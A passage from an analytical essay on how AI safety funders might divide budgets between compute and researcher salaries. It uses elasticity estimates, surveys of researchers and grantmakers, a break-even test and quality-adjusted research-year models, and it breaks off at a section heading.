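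The two versions give such different answers for the same companies because they price compute differently. In both, the companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. But the price of a single calculation fell steeply relative to wages, while the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. For instance, if calculations become four times cheaper while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold, one such run costs 25 times as much. Compute looks like a substitute for staff if its share of spending grows as its price falls relative to wages, and like a complement if its share grows as its relative price rises.

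If the price of compute halves, the best compute share for the team with $1 million rises from 30% to 56% with a σ of 2.58, but falls to 18% with a σ of 0.

### How much weight the company estimates can bear

Whitfill and Wu's work offers little guidance on how to divide a budget, mainly because they had almost no data on research compute. They had a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, so they estimated each company's research compute in each year as a third of its estimated training compute.

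This problem is most serious in the second version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments is the same at every company in every year because of how the figures were put together. Training compute is also on both sides of the equation. Once the analysis holds it fixed, compute per employee can vary only because the number of employees varies. So the estimate of −0.10 reflects how headcount moved with prices and contains hardly any information about experiments. The excellent fit, with 98% of the variation explained, is less impressive for the same reason.

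Whitfill and Wu's assumed ratio of experiment compute to training compute, one to three, may be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. Different definitions of "training" may account for some of the gap. A wrong ratio would not affect the first estimate if the true ratio had stayed constant over the decade, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

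The other data have problems too. The headcounts include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites.

Whitfill and Wu reran the analysis in several ways and describe the results as qualitatively similar. That is true of the second version, where every estimate is close to zero or negative, but the first version is less robust. Its σ falls to 1.49 when the data include only the years from 2020 onwards, with a standard error large enough that the true value could easily be 1. It falls to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently, which makes the inputs mild complements and reverses the advice about how to react to prices.

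The right split between compute and salaries depends on how large an experiment has to be before anyone learns something from it, so a funder shouldn't pick either headline number.

### Is there anything newer?

There doesn't seem to be a better estimate yet. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, reviewed the evidence again in September 2026. They call the 2025 findings "inconclusive" and list no other estimate for compute used in experiments.

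*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a σ of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, taken from earlier economic models. The compute in that paper also runs AI systems that do the work of researchers, so its σ describes how readily artificial labour replaces human labour and is of little use for judging experiments.

The research organisation Forethought makes a more direct argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It thinks σ for AI research is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but one of the reasons for it bears on Whitfill and Wu's second version. Over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell sharply. Progress should have slowed if it required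 a fixed number of these experiments per researcher, but it did not.

That seems a good reason to doubt that σ is zero, because researchers evidently found ways to learn from experiments that were small compared with the largest models.

Another approach is to skip σ and look at what a well-informed company spends. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises the cost of its research, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, which generalises the Cobb-Douglas result. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applies this to OpenAI. In 2024 the company spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute's share was 59%. That share rises to about 75% if the calculation counts only research staff and includes their equity and a wider range of research costs.

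If we take γ at OpenAI to be two-thirds, it is nearly twice the figure for computer vision. A team that spends 30% of its budget on compute would then produce a quarter less than it could, if the same γ applies to its work. But the calculation only reflects what OpenAI's managers believe compute is worth. They could be wrong, or they could be buying chips early to keep them from competitors.

### Do these results carry over to safety research?

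A safety nonprofit can't just copy OpenAI's split, even if that split is optimal for OpenAI, because the nonprofit pays different prices. Different prices change the best split unless σ is exactly 1. Suppose a company should spend 67% of its budget on compute, and a nonprofit does identical work but pays its researchers half as much. The nonprofit's best compute share is 80% if σ is 0, and 40% if σ is 2.58.

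The work isn't identical, either. OpenAI's experiments are mostly meant to make its next model better, so they have to say something about models of that size. A safety researcher may be happy with a small open-weight model. To allow for this, let m be the compute that one useful experiment needs. The price of an experiment is then rm, and the spending ratio becomes

rK / (wL) = (γ/(1−γ))^σ · (w/(rm))^(σ−1)

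If a researcher can keep using the same small model, the amount of compute each experiment needs stays the same, so experiments get cheaper whenever chips do. This resembles Whitfill and Wu's first version. If a researcher has to keep up with the strongest models, the compute each experiment needs may grow faster than the price of compute falls, as in their second version.

Most safety researchers who study strong models are somewhere in between, because they don't train those models themselves. They fine-tune a model that somebody else paid to train, or they buy tokens. Their experiments get more expensive when the best model's tokens do, but the price of those tokens rose 60% in the past year, and the cost of training runs has grown much faster than that.

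It is unclear whether small models are good enough, even for research that only tries to make AI more capable. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were unsure how far many small experiments could replace large ones, because some new algorithms work at large scale but not at small scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that much of the measured progress in algorithms comes from a few changes that pay off mainly in large training runs. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats the issue as a crux in forecasting how fast AI will improve.

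In safety research, the right split probably depends on what the researcher is trying to show. The Llama 2 experiment could be cheap because one good example was enough to make the point. Someone who wants to show that a safety method will keep working has to test it on larger models too, so they have a much stronger case for a large compute budget.

### Theory, interpretability and large training studies

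These differences lead to very different budgets across fields. The values of γ in this part are illustrative guesses, because nobody seems to have estimated γ for safety research.

A theorist who tries to prove what an ideal reasoner would do needs a laptop and perhaps a few small simulations. If γ is 0.02, the best way to divide $1 million is to spend $20,000 on compute and the rest on 3.9 researchers. Spending 30% on compute, which suits an experimental team, would reduce the theorists' output by about a quarter. A theorist who uses AI models as research assistants needs more compute, but that spending is in effect spending on labour.

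Interpretability has a large fixed cost because sparse autoencoders are expensive to train, at roughly $120,000 for the Gemma Scope set, but fairly cheap to use. Suppose a team with $1 million needs a similar set and γ for the remaining work is 0.1. If it has to train its own, it should set aside the $120,000 first and use the rule to divide the other $880,000. That gives $88,000 of further compute and 3.2 researchers, bringing compute to 21% of the whole budget. If another group has already released a suitable set, the team needs only $100,000 of compute and can afford 3.6 researchers.

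So two interpretability teams can do the same kind of work equally well with compute shares of 21% and 10%. A funder who compared only the shares might wrongly conclude that one team was careless.

Large training studies come closest to needing compute and people in fixed proportions. A team testing whether a safety method gets weaker as models grow might train four models, each with four times the compute of the one before. If the smallest costs 1 unit, the four cost 1, 4, 16 and 64, so the largest makes up about 75% of the total. A team with half the money can't train the largest model, and hiring another researcher won't make up for it. The equal-return rule doesn't work here, so the funder has to compare the whole study with and without the largest model.

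Even then, the team can substitute between compute and people more easily over several years than within a month. Forethought points out that estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, because people reorganise their work around whatever they have plenty of. A team that loses its compute halfway through a training study may waste most of what it has already spent. With a year's notice, it could have picked a question that smaller models can answer. A funder who wants to change a team's split should therefore do it when the next project starts.

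### Finding the split for a particular team

A funder can get a rough estimate of γ with a survey. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. The same three questions would work for a safety team.

Suppose the head of a team says that doubling compute would produce 20% more research and doubling the number of researchers would produce 50% more. The elasticities are the base-2 logarithms of 1.2 and 1.5, which are about 0.26 and 0.58. Compute should then get 0.26/(0.26 + 0.58), or about 31%, of the budget.

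The answer about doubling both inputs gives a hint about σ. If the Cobb-Douglas formula is right, the two gains multiply, so doubling both produces 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 times the research. If the head of the team expects research output to double instead, each input is worth more when the other grows too, so they are complements and a bad split loses more research than the first table suggests. An answer of 1.6 would suggest that they are substitutes.

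People are not very good at answering questions like these, and a grantee may answer with the next grant in mind. Ho and Whitfill would prefer trials with randomly chosen compute budgets, but randomising staff as well is expensive, and a team of three is too small to learn much from. For most grants, asking the three questions is probably the best a funder can do, and because σ may well be close to 1, a rough answer may be good enough.

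## Is safety research short of compute or short of people?

Several groups have surveyed AI researchers and their employers on questions like these. Most say that good people are harder to find than anything else. But the surveys cover different kinds of research, and the evidence about safety organisations mostly compares the shortage of people with the shortage of money in general, not compute specifically.

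### What AI researchers said in 2022

The largest survey is reported in *The Main Resource is the Human*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) describe in *Resource Democratization* how they built a list of about 31,000 people in the United States who had published in leading AI venues or held AI jobs in industry. By July 2022, 410 people had completed the survey and another 123 had answered part of it. Two-thirds of those who finished worked at universities.

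In a survey, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data.

A funder can learn little from this about where to spend the next dollar. Almost any project needs skilled people, but only some need *large* amounts of compute, so the wording alone could produce a gap. A more relevant question asked what respondents would spend the money on first if their current project's budget doubled. 52% said they would hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth said they would buy compute.

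Respondents also turned down or abandoned projects for lack of data or available researchers more often than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected a project because of limited compute. But 76% had at least sometimes revised a project for that reason, and limited researcher availability was about as common a reason for revisions. So a shortage of compute seems to shrink projects more often than it stops them. That can still be a serious loss if researchers cut the repeat of an experiment on a larger model.

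The people who already used the most compute worried most about running short, and CSET reports that they more often made compute their first priority for extra money. Their answers are probably a better guide for a safety team that fine-tunes and tests large models than the average, which includes people who used hardly any GPU time. The survey is also old, having closed a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

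### How much compute academics have

In a later survey, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 229 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, reported how many GPUs they could use. Of the respondents, 62% had fewer than eight, while 15 people together had about 86% of all the GPUs.

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget to rent more from a cloud company. Two-thirds rated their institution's cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower, which meant some experiments they wanted to run were too expensive.

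Fifty people, most of them PhD students, is a small sample. But *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026) still uses what appear to be the same figures, so there may be no better data.

Khandelwal and colleagues also tested how far skill could make up for missing hardware. Training Pythia-1B, a small language model, on four A100s (the data-centre chips that preceded the H100) would take 41 days with standard settings and 18 days with the best settings they found. That is a bigger speedup than doubling the number of chips could give, and other labs can reuse the settings for free.

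A shortage of GPUs doesn't prove that more of them would improve research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,889 accepted papers on foundation models, the large models that people adapt to many tasks. The median paper used four GPUs. The number of GPUs correlated only modestly with citations, although total processing power correlated more strongly. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a paper on natural language processing, makes a similar claim in its title.

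But citation studies miss the projects that researchers gave up for lack of compute. An academic with four GPUs picks a question that four GPUs can answer. Projects are also getting bigger. Among natural language processing papers that reported how many GPUs they used, the share using only one or two fell from 49.5% in 2020 to 35.9% in 2025.

### Safety organisations want experienced people

In safety research, the most prominent complaints are about a shortage of people. Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 that promising projects outnumber the people available to work on them. The founders of Resolution, the alignment organisation to which it gave $160 million, say the shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is one of the bottlenecks to spending money in the field. They admit they may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people.

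Beginners are not in short supply. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts on hiring, forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. That acceptance rate exaggerates the surplus, because one person can apply to several programmes. Many programmes also leave places unfilled, either because too few applicants meet the standard or because the programmes are bad at spotting the ones who do.

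Fellows run into trouble when they look for jobs. MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* draws on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, mainly about technical safety. A senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the quality of the work drops, so even organisations with money to hire look for people who need hardly any supervision.

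About 80% of MATS alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If the same share of this year's fellows did so, roughly 1,600 to 2,000 juniors would join the field in one year. That assumption is optimistic because MATS is unusually prestigious. At four juniors per supervisor, they would need roughly 400 to 500 supervisors.

People also often cite a broader consensus. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which covers 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential risk, lists as a point of broad agreement that talent, not funding, limits the field. That claim came from memos attendees wrote rather than from a survey question, and some commenters objected that the organisers had mostly invited people who think alike. Only 15% of respondents put technical safety research among the fields that most needed more resources, well behind policy and advocacy, so the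 talent they had in mind may not have been researchers.

The claim that safety research is limited by "talent, not funding" is also a comparison of people with money, and money buys compute. A field with more money than people to spend it on can afford a lot of compute for each researcher.

### Signs of a compute shortage in safety research

Nobody seems to have surveyed safety researchers about the experiments they dropped or scaled down because they lacked compute. The available evidence is less direct and comes largely from universities.

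The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs a free compute cluster for safety researchers. Past users include the researchers who ran the cheap Llama 2 experiment. According to the center's *Compute Cluster* page, many researchers outside industry can't do advanced safety work because large models are expensive and awkward to run. But the cluster currently takes new outside applications only from people with safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, another funder.

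Researchers who are given access still have to queue. The Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form* limits jobs to 48 hours without special permission and gives lower priority to those that need many GPUs. Before conference deadlines, users may be unable to reserve any GPUs.

A queue for free GPUs is weak evidence of their value, because people will run experiments on them that they would never pay for. Researchers choosing compute over other kinds of help is stronger evidence. When Gelles and colleagues asked which government resources would be useful, 325 people chose grant money, 268 chose compute, and 148 chose technical staff. This counts slightly against the view that researchers are mainly short of people, although many respondents may have doubted that the government would send them good staff.

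Funders have met some of this demand. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals, for example, let researchers apply for compute alone. This shows that Open Philanthropy thought researchers might need compute, but not how much they lacked.

The gap with AI companies is widest for anyone who wants to train a large model. Allen and Taufer note that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, while Epoch AI identified none from universities. Working at a company doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that safety researchers there compete for compute with colleagues who make models more capable and with paying customers.

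The largest requests come from groups that plan to have AI agents do much of their research. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from successful automation, which it says will take "lots of tokens". It set out to raise $100–150 million and to prepare for at least ten times as much if its early attempts work. With its planned staff of 40 to 80, $1 billion would be $12.5–25 million per person.

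*Theory uplift differentially benefits safety* (2026) argues that almost nobody is building the tools to turn more than $100 million of compute credits into useful mathematics for safety. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, thinks the main bottleneck is human judgement about which questions to ask. If they are right, using even a very large compute budget well depends on a few good people.

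### The time of grantmakers

A team with good researchers and a use for more compute can still fail to get it because nobody at a foundation has time to review its proposal. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million. It says that when it hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually goes unspent for another year.

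A grantmaker who distributes $30 million a year in 1,800 working hours grants nearly $17,000 an hour. At that rate, a $5,000 request for compute would get 18 minutes of attention. An hour of the grantmaker's time is worth less than $17,000, because unspent money can be granted the next year, but the calculation helps explain why small requests fare badly.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that Coefficient Giving needs so many more people. He said he could name five organisations that could absorb another $10 million, and that the fund's temporary staff manage to pick such groups after a month or two of investigation.

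Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the appeal for grantmakers, replied that some groups want money from other funders, some wouldn't use more money well enough to meet the bar for funding, and others are waiting for someone to review them. He also expects new staff to spend much of their time recruiting founders, which takes much more time per dollar than answering applications.

His reply seems reasonable, but he also concedes part of the objection. If reviewing known groups is fairly quick, the shortage of grantmakers mainly holds back new organisations and small requests.

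Such a shortage favours large grants to teams a funder already knows. Coefficient Giving says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. A funder may be able to double a trusted team's compute budget with a single decision, but may have to find a founder before spending the same amount on a new team. Open Philanthropy also warned in its 2025 call that new organisations would face more checks and a higher bar.

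This makes compute convenient to fund, but doesn't make it more valuable. A busy grantmaker who compares only the paperwork will fund too much of it. It would usually be better to give the trusted team one larger grant and let it divide the money, because the team knows what it is short of.

One large grant also saves researchers time. *What research commons can learn from UBI* cites a 2018 survey in which principal investigators, the scientists who lead funded projects, reported spending 16% of their time preparing proposals and another 6.3% on administration before an award. A funder that requires a new application for each batch of compute uses up the time of researchers, who are supposed to be scarce.

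### Should funders respond by spending more on salaries?

Whether more money should go to salaries depends on how many researchers it would add, which may be very few if good people are hard to hire.

Suppose that 1% higher pay brings in ε% more researchers (ε is the Greek letter epsilon). A funder large enough to affect pay across the field can't easily give the higher salary only to the new recruit, because everyone else will want it too. If each researcher's full cost is w, the total cost of adding one more is

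w(1 + 1/ε)

Here w pays for the new researcher and w/ε pays for everyone else's raise. The equal-return rule should use this higher cost in place of w. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, the best ratio of compute spending to spending on people becomes

rK / (wL) = (γ/(1−γ)) · (1 + 1/ε)

The table uses a full cost of $250,000 and a γ of 0.3, as in the million-dollar example.

| ε | Cost of adding one researcher | Best share for compute |
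|---|---|---|
| Very large | $250,000 | 30% |
| 2 | $375,000 | 39% |
| 1 | $500,000 | 46% |
| 0.5 | $750,000 | 56% |

So the less higher salaries attract new researchers, the more of the budget should go to compute for the existing ones. Nobody seems to have measured ε for safety researchers, so the table shows only the direction of the effect. The effect is weaker if compute can't easily replace people, and it disappears if σ is 0.

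A small donor won't push up pay across the field, but each salary they fund may still add less than one researcher to it. If half of an organisation's recruits would otherwise have done equally useful safety work elsewhere, each extra year of research costs two years' salary. Resolution acknowledges this problem.

There are still good reasons to spend on people. A raise that keeps a strong researcher from leaving safety work saves a year of research that compute may not replace. Higher pay also attracts more people over several years than within one, because changing careers takes time. Some salaries also ease the shortage directly. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists research managers among the hardest people to find but notes that a great manager needn't be a great researcher, so organisations could look for them outside their usual networks.

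Funding compute looks most attractive where someone else already pays good researchers' salaries. A professor whose university covers salaries may have several students sharing four GPUs, and a safety funder can buy them more without hiring anyone. More compute funding would probably help less for a fellow who can already spend $16,000 a month on compute.

A funder can also ask an organisation about its last few attempts to hire. If it found good candidates and couldn't afford them, more salary funding will probably let it hire more people. If the job stayed empty and nobody turned it down over pay, a bigger salary budget is unlikely to fill it.

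## How much compute is worth a researcher-year?

A researcher whose full cost is $250,000 a year may do work worth much more or much less than that. In *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019), 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, counts the value a hire adds as the extra impact they bring minus their salary, their managers' time and any other costs of hiring.

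Small differences in output can make a big difference to the value a hire adds after management costs. In one of 80,000 Hours' examples, each hire takes up $100,000 of management time a year. A hire who produces $110,000 of value adds $10,000 after that cost, while one who produces 36% more, $150,000, adds five times as much, $50,000.

A funder choosing between compute and another researcher doesn't need to put a dollar value on safety research, which nobody can do reliably.

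### The break-even test

Suppose a funder could spend a team's extra money all on compute or all on new hires. The team has N researchers who together produce Q units of research a year, and the extra money is kN dollars, or k dollars per current researcher.

Spent on compute, the money raises output by some fraction g, which adds gQ. Spent on people, it pays for kN/c new hires, where c is the full cost of each. The present researchers produce Q/N each on average. If a new hire produces q times as much as that, the new hires together add

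(kN/c) · q · (Q/N) = qkQ/c

Compute is the better buy if gQ is larger than this, which means

g > qk/c

For example, giving each of five researchers $50,000 of compute costs $250,000, which could instead cover the full cost of one new hire. If the new hire would be as productive as the others, hiring them would raise the team's output by 20%, so compute is the better purchase only if it raises output by more than 20%. If the new hire would be half as productive, the threshold is 10%.

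| Extra compute per researcher per year | Gain needed if the hire is equally productive | Gain needed if the hire is half as productive |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 4% | 2% |
| $50,000 | 20% | 10% |
| $192,000 | 77% | 38% |
| $600,000 | 240% | 120% |

A technical MATS fellow who used the full allowance all year would be in the third row. The last row shows the sceptic's figure of $50,000 a month. At that rate, compute has to make each researcher 3.4 times as productive to beat hiring equally good people, which is a lot to expect unless the work requires a large training run.

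The test doesn't depend on the value of the research. If each unit of research is worth V dollars, compute adds VgQ and hiring adds VqkQ/c, so V cancels when the two are compared. A funder who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a thousand should therefore make the same choice as one who puts it at one in three.

V cancels only if compute and the new hire would produce the same sort of research. If the choice is between a bigger experiment and a theorist, the funder has to judge the relative value of the two kinds of work. V also has to be positive, because if the team's research does harm, the option that produces more of it is worse.

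### How productive is one more hire?

There is some evidence that q is usually less than 1. In *Research groups*, Cook and colleagues (2015) asked the heads of British biology groups how many people worked for them and counted the papers each group had published over five years. In the 398 groups they analysed, a group twice as large published only about 48% more papers.

The average group had 7.3 people, including its head, and published 22 papers, or about three per person. But each additional member was associated with only about 1.9 more papers, which puts q at roughly 0.6. That lowers the threshold for $50,000 of compute from 20% to about 12%.

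Cook and colleagues found no sign that big groups were inefficient, because a straight line fitted the data about as well as a curve. The head of a group seems to account for about ten papers regardless of the group's size, and output then rises by a constant amount per member. So a hire who can lead their own project may be worth more than an average team member, while one who needs a supervisor is probably worth less.

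I wouldn't rely on the exact figure. Papers are a crude measure of research, results from biology may not apply to AI safety, and group size explained less than a fifth of the variation in output. Successful group heads also find it easier to attract staff, so some of the 1.9 papers may be due to the head, and the true q may be even lower.

The cost of a hire can also be underestimated. If supervising the new hire takes $100,000 of senior researchers' time on top of the $250,000, c rises to $350,000, and with q at 0.6, compute needs to raise output by only about 9%. Larger experiments also take up senior researchers' time, though probably less of it on a team that already runs experiments.

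### Quality-adjusted research years

A single number for q depends on many unstated judgements about who the hire is and what they will work on. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* makes these judgements explicit, using a model built for the Center for AI Safety. The model measures research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist who is at the peak of their career and of average ability for the machine learning field. The scientist works on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models resist inputs designed to fool them.

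Other people's work counts for more or less than this. For one person, the model calculates

QARYs = s · a · ∫ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · m(t) dt

over the next 60 years. Here s depends on the person's job, and is 1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor and 0.1 for an engineer or PhD student. Ability, a, is relative to the average machine learning researcher. The terms inside the integral change over time: h is the share of a full-time year spent on research, r is the relevance of the topic, p is productivity compared with the person's peak, d is a discount for later work, and m is the chance that the person is still in AI. The benefit of a programme is the number of QARYs with it minus the number without it.

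In the simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist who works on adversarial robustness for 58 years. Without the programme, none of them would do relevant work. The programme therefore produces 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs before discounting, or 58 QARYs per $1 million.

As a baseline, the model includes paying a scientist for one year, or a PhD student for five, to work on trojans (behaviours that someone has hidden in an AI model and can set off with a trigger).

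| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a ten-day programme for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| The Center's former summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |

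In the model, one scientist produces 84 research years in a year, mainly because of two assumptions: the scientist is ten times as able as average, and trojans are ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Together these give 100, which smaller adjustments reduce to 84. If trojans are only as relevant as adversarial robustness, the result is 8.4.

The estimates depend just as much on when the research happens. In the model, research a year from now is worth 20% less than research today, on the grounds that early work can shape a field while it is still small. This and the other adjustments for time cut the estimated value of the stipends from 18,000 QARYs per $1 million to 340, because most undergraduates won't do research for years. Some people would instead value later research more, since the most useful safety work may need more advanced models than exist today. The assumptions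 are described in the analysis as "first-pass guesses", and most came from a short moment of thought.

The model has no entry for compute, but a compute grant can enter through p because compute makes a researcher more productive. If $50,000 of compute raised the baseline scientist's output by 20%, it would add about 17 QARYs, or 340 per $1 million, twice the rate from hiring a second scientist of the same kind. The two options would be equally cost-effective at a gain of 10%. The break-even test gives the same answer, because $50,000 is 10% of this scientist's $500,000 cost.

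Compute can also change what a researcher works on. A researcher who can afford to test a large model for a tenth of the year, and whose findings are twice as relevant during that time, also produces 10% more QARYs. A funder who considered only speed would miss this gain. Compute is also often available sooner than a new colleague. If finding the right person takes a year, the 20% discount reduces a q of 1 to 0.8.

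QARYs from different evaluators aren't always comparable. In a discussion of *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, the evaluator of this training programme for new researchers estimated that it produces 333 QARYs per $1 million, with each new researcher costing $30,000 and contributing ten discounted years of work. This is twice the estimate for paying the Center's scientist, but that estimate gave the scientist's year a hundredfold weight for ability and topic, while the camp estimate simply assumed that the ten years were quality-adjusted.

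### What organisations said they would give up for a hire

Funders can use QARYs to rank ways of producing research, but not to work out what the research is worth in money. One way to estimate that is to ask employers. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) surveyed 37 leaders and staff of effective altruist organisations, including several that worked on AI safety. It reports how much money respondents said they would have needed to make up for a typical recent hire not working, for them or anyone else, for three years.

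The median answer was $3 million for a senior hire ($1 million a year) and $450,000 for a junior one ($150,000 a year). Answers for senior hires ranged from $380,000 at the 10th percentile to $20 million at the 90th. In response to another question, 18 people estimated what Open Philanthropy should pay to add one person able to get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. Their median estimate was $2.5 million.

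80,000 Hours told readers not to rely on these numbers and gave its reasons in a 2019 reassessment. Most respondents probably thought about the question for only a couple of minutes. Losing a colleague is also much easier to picture than everything the money could do instead. Finally, keeping a recent hire is worth more than setting out to find another, because repeating the hiring process might take a month of senior staff time.

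The explanation most relevant to compute is that some of the organisations could raise money easily. An organisation with more money than it can use will ask for an enormous sum to give up a staff member, because another million dollars is worth little to it. In that case, the answers reflect the low value of extra money to the organisation rather than a high value for people. The organisation presumably had no good use for a million dollars of compute either, or it would have asked a donor for the money. That may well have been true of most of these groups in 2018, when few of them ran large experiments, but their answers are a poor guide to what compute is worth to a team that trains and tests models in 2026.

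### Hassan's model

Others have tried to calculate the value from the risk itself. In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (2026), Hazem Hassan, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, tried to work out whether he should become a safety researcher or start a business and give away the profits. He wanted a lower bound that would persuade sceptical friends, so he tried to pick cautious inputs.

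| Input | Default value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Wrongly attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety |
| Working years before AI can do the job | 3.6 | Graduation in 2029 and a forecast for general AI |
| Research produced | 1.7 average researcher-years, out of 15,000 for the field | Productivity data from Norwegian universities |
| Cut in risk when total research doubles | 5% of the risk | A comment on an internet forum |
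| Share of the work that nobody else would have done | 30% | Hassan's judgement |
| People at stake | 90 billion | Future births, less the risk of extinction from other causes |
| Cost of saving a life through GiveWell | $4,000 | GiveWell's published range |

Hassan's estimate of the number of people at stake includes future generations but doesn't assume that humanity spreads across the galaxy. He assumed 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance per generation that something other than AI wipes everyone out, which gives about 165 billion future people. He halved this because civilisation might recover from an AI catastrophe, then added the people alive today.

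The total for the career was $13.6 million. Hassan then argued that donations to GiveWell are worth only about 74% of their face value if powerful AI is near, because it might end poverty anyway or kill the people the donations saved. Dividing the total by 0.74 gives $18.4 million, or $5.1 million for each of the 3.6 years.

In May, a member of Samotsvety pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate of the risk was 25% rather than 0.75%, and that the 2026 AI timelines forecast Hassan had cited didn't exist. Hassan had used an AI model to find sources and couldn't say where 0.75% came from. If nothing else changed, a risk of 25% would multiply his result by 33, to about $170 million a year. He left the article as it was, with a warning that other numbers might also be wrong, and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

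Multiplying the inputs in the table gives about 1,650 lives, worth $6.6 million at $4,000 each, or about half of Hassan's total. His calculator may credit the researcher with an average share of the field's progress instead of the smaller effect of adding one more person. He reports that the result falls to $1 million a year if each doubling of research cuts the risk by 3% instead of 5%, but a proportional fall would leave about $3 million.

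Still, the sceptical Samotsvety member thought most of the other inputs looked reasonable, and errors of this size are small compared with the uncertainty about the risk. A more basic objection is that research might do harm. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for Rethink Priorities, commented that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the danger of misaligned AI, thinks the hard part is having any positive effect, since even useless work distracts people from better work.

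If Dickens is right, V may not cancel in the break-even test. He would have preferred more theoretical work that doesn't help companies sell AI, but compute mostly goes to experiments on current models. A funder who shares this worry should compare the likely effects of the particular experiment and the particular hire, not just how much research each would produce.

In Hassan's model, a 20% gain in one researcher's output is worth about $1 million a year with the original risk figure and $34 million with the corrected one. With either figure, the gain is worth exactly as much as a fifth of an equally good hire, so the dollar value matters little to a funder who thinks the research is good and is choosing between compute and people.

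### How far apart the estimates are

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* values a year of research at about one life saved in its low estimate and at a £62.5 million donation in its middle estimate. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates in its main model that one more person in the field averts about 49 microdooms over a career, where a microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. Averting one microdoom saves an expected 8,000 of the people now alive. Saving that many lives at $5,000 each would cost $40 million, so a career is worth about $2 billion.

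| Source | What it values | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, median answer | One year of a junior hire | $150,000 |
| 80,000 Hours, median answer | One year of a senior hire | $1 million |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain*, low | One year of research | About one life |
| Hassan, original inputs | One year of research | $5.1 million |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain*, middle | One year of research | £62.5 million |
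| *Microdooms* | A career | $2 billion |

The dollar figures also aren't directly comparable, because the survey's refer to money for the respondents' own organisations, while Hassan's refer to donations to GiveWell's charities. Someone who thinks a year of a researcher's work is worth as much as $5.1 million in donations to those charities shouldn't pay $5.1 million for it, because the same money might pay for 20 researchers.

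A funder could use figures from this table to justify or reject almost any compute bill. It therefore seems better to use the break-even test wherever it applies and to save these estimates for deciding whether to fund research at all.

### Is a researcher-year a sensible unit?

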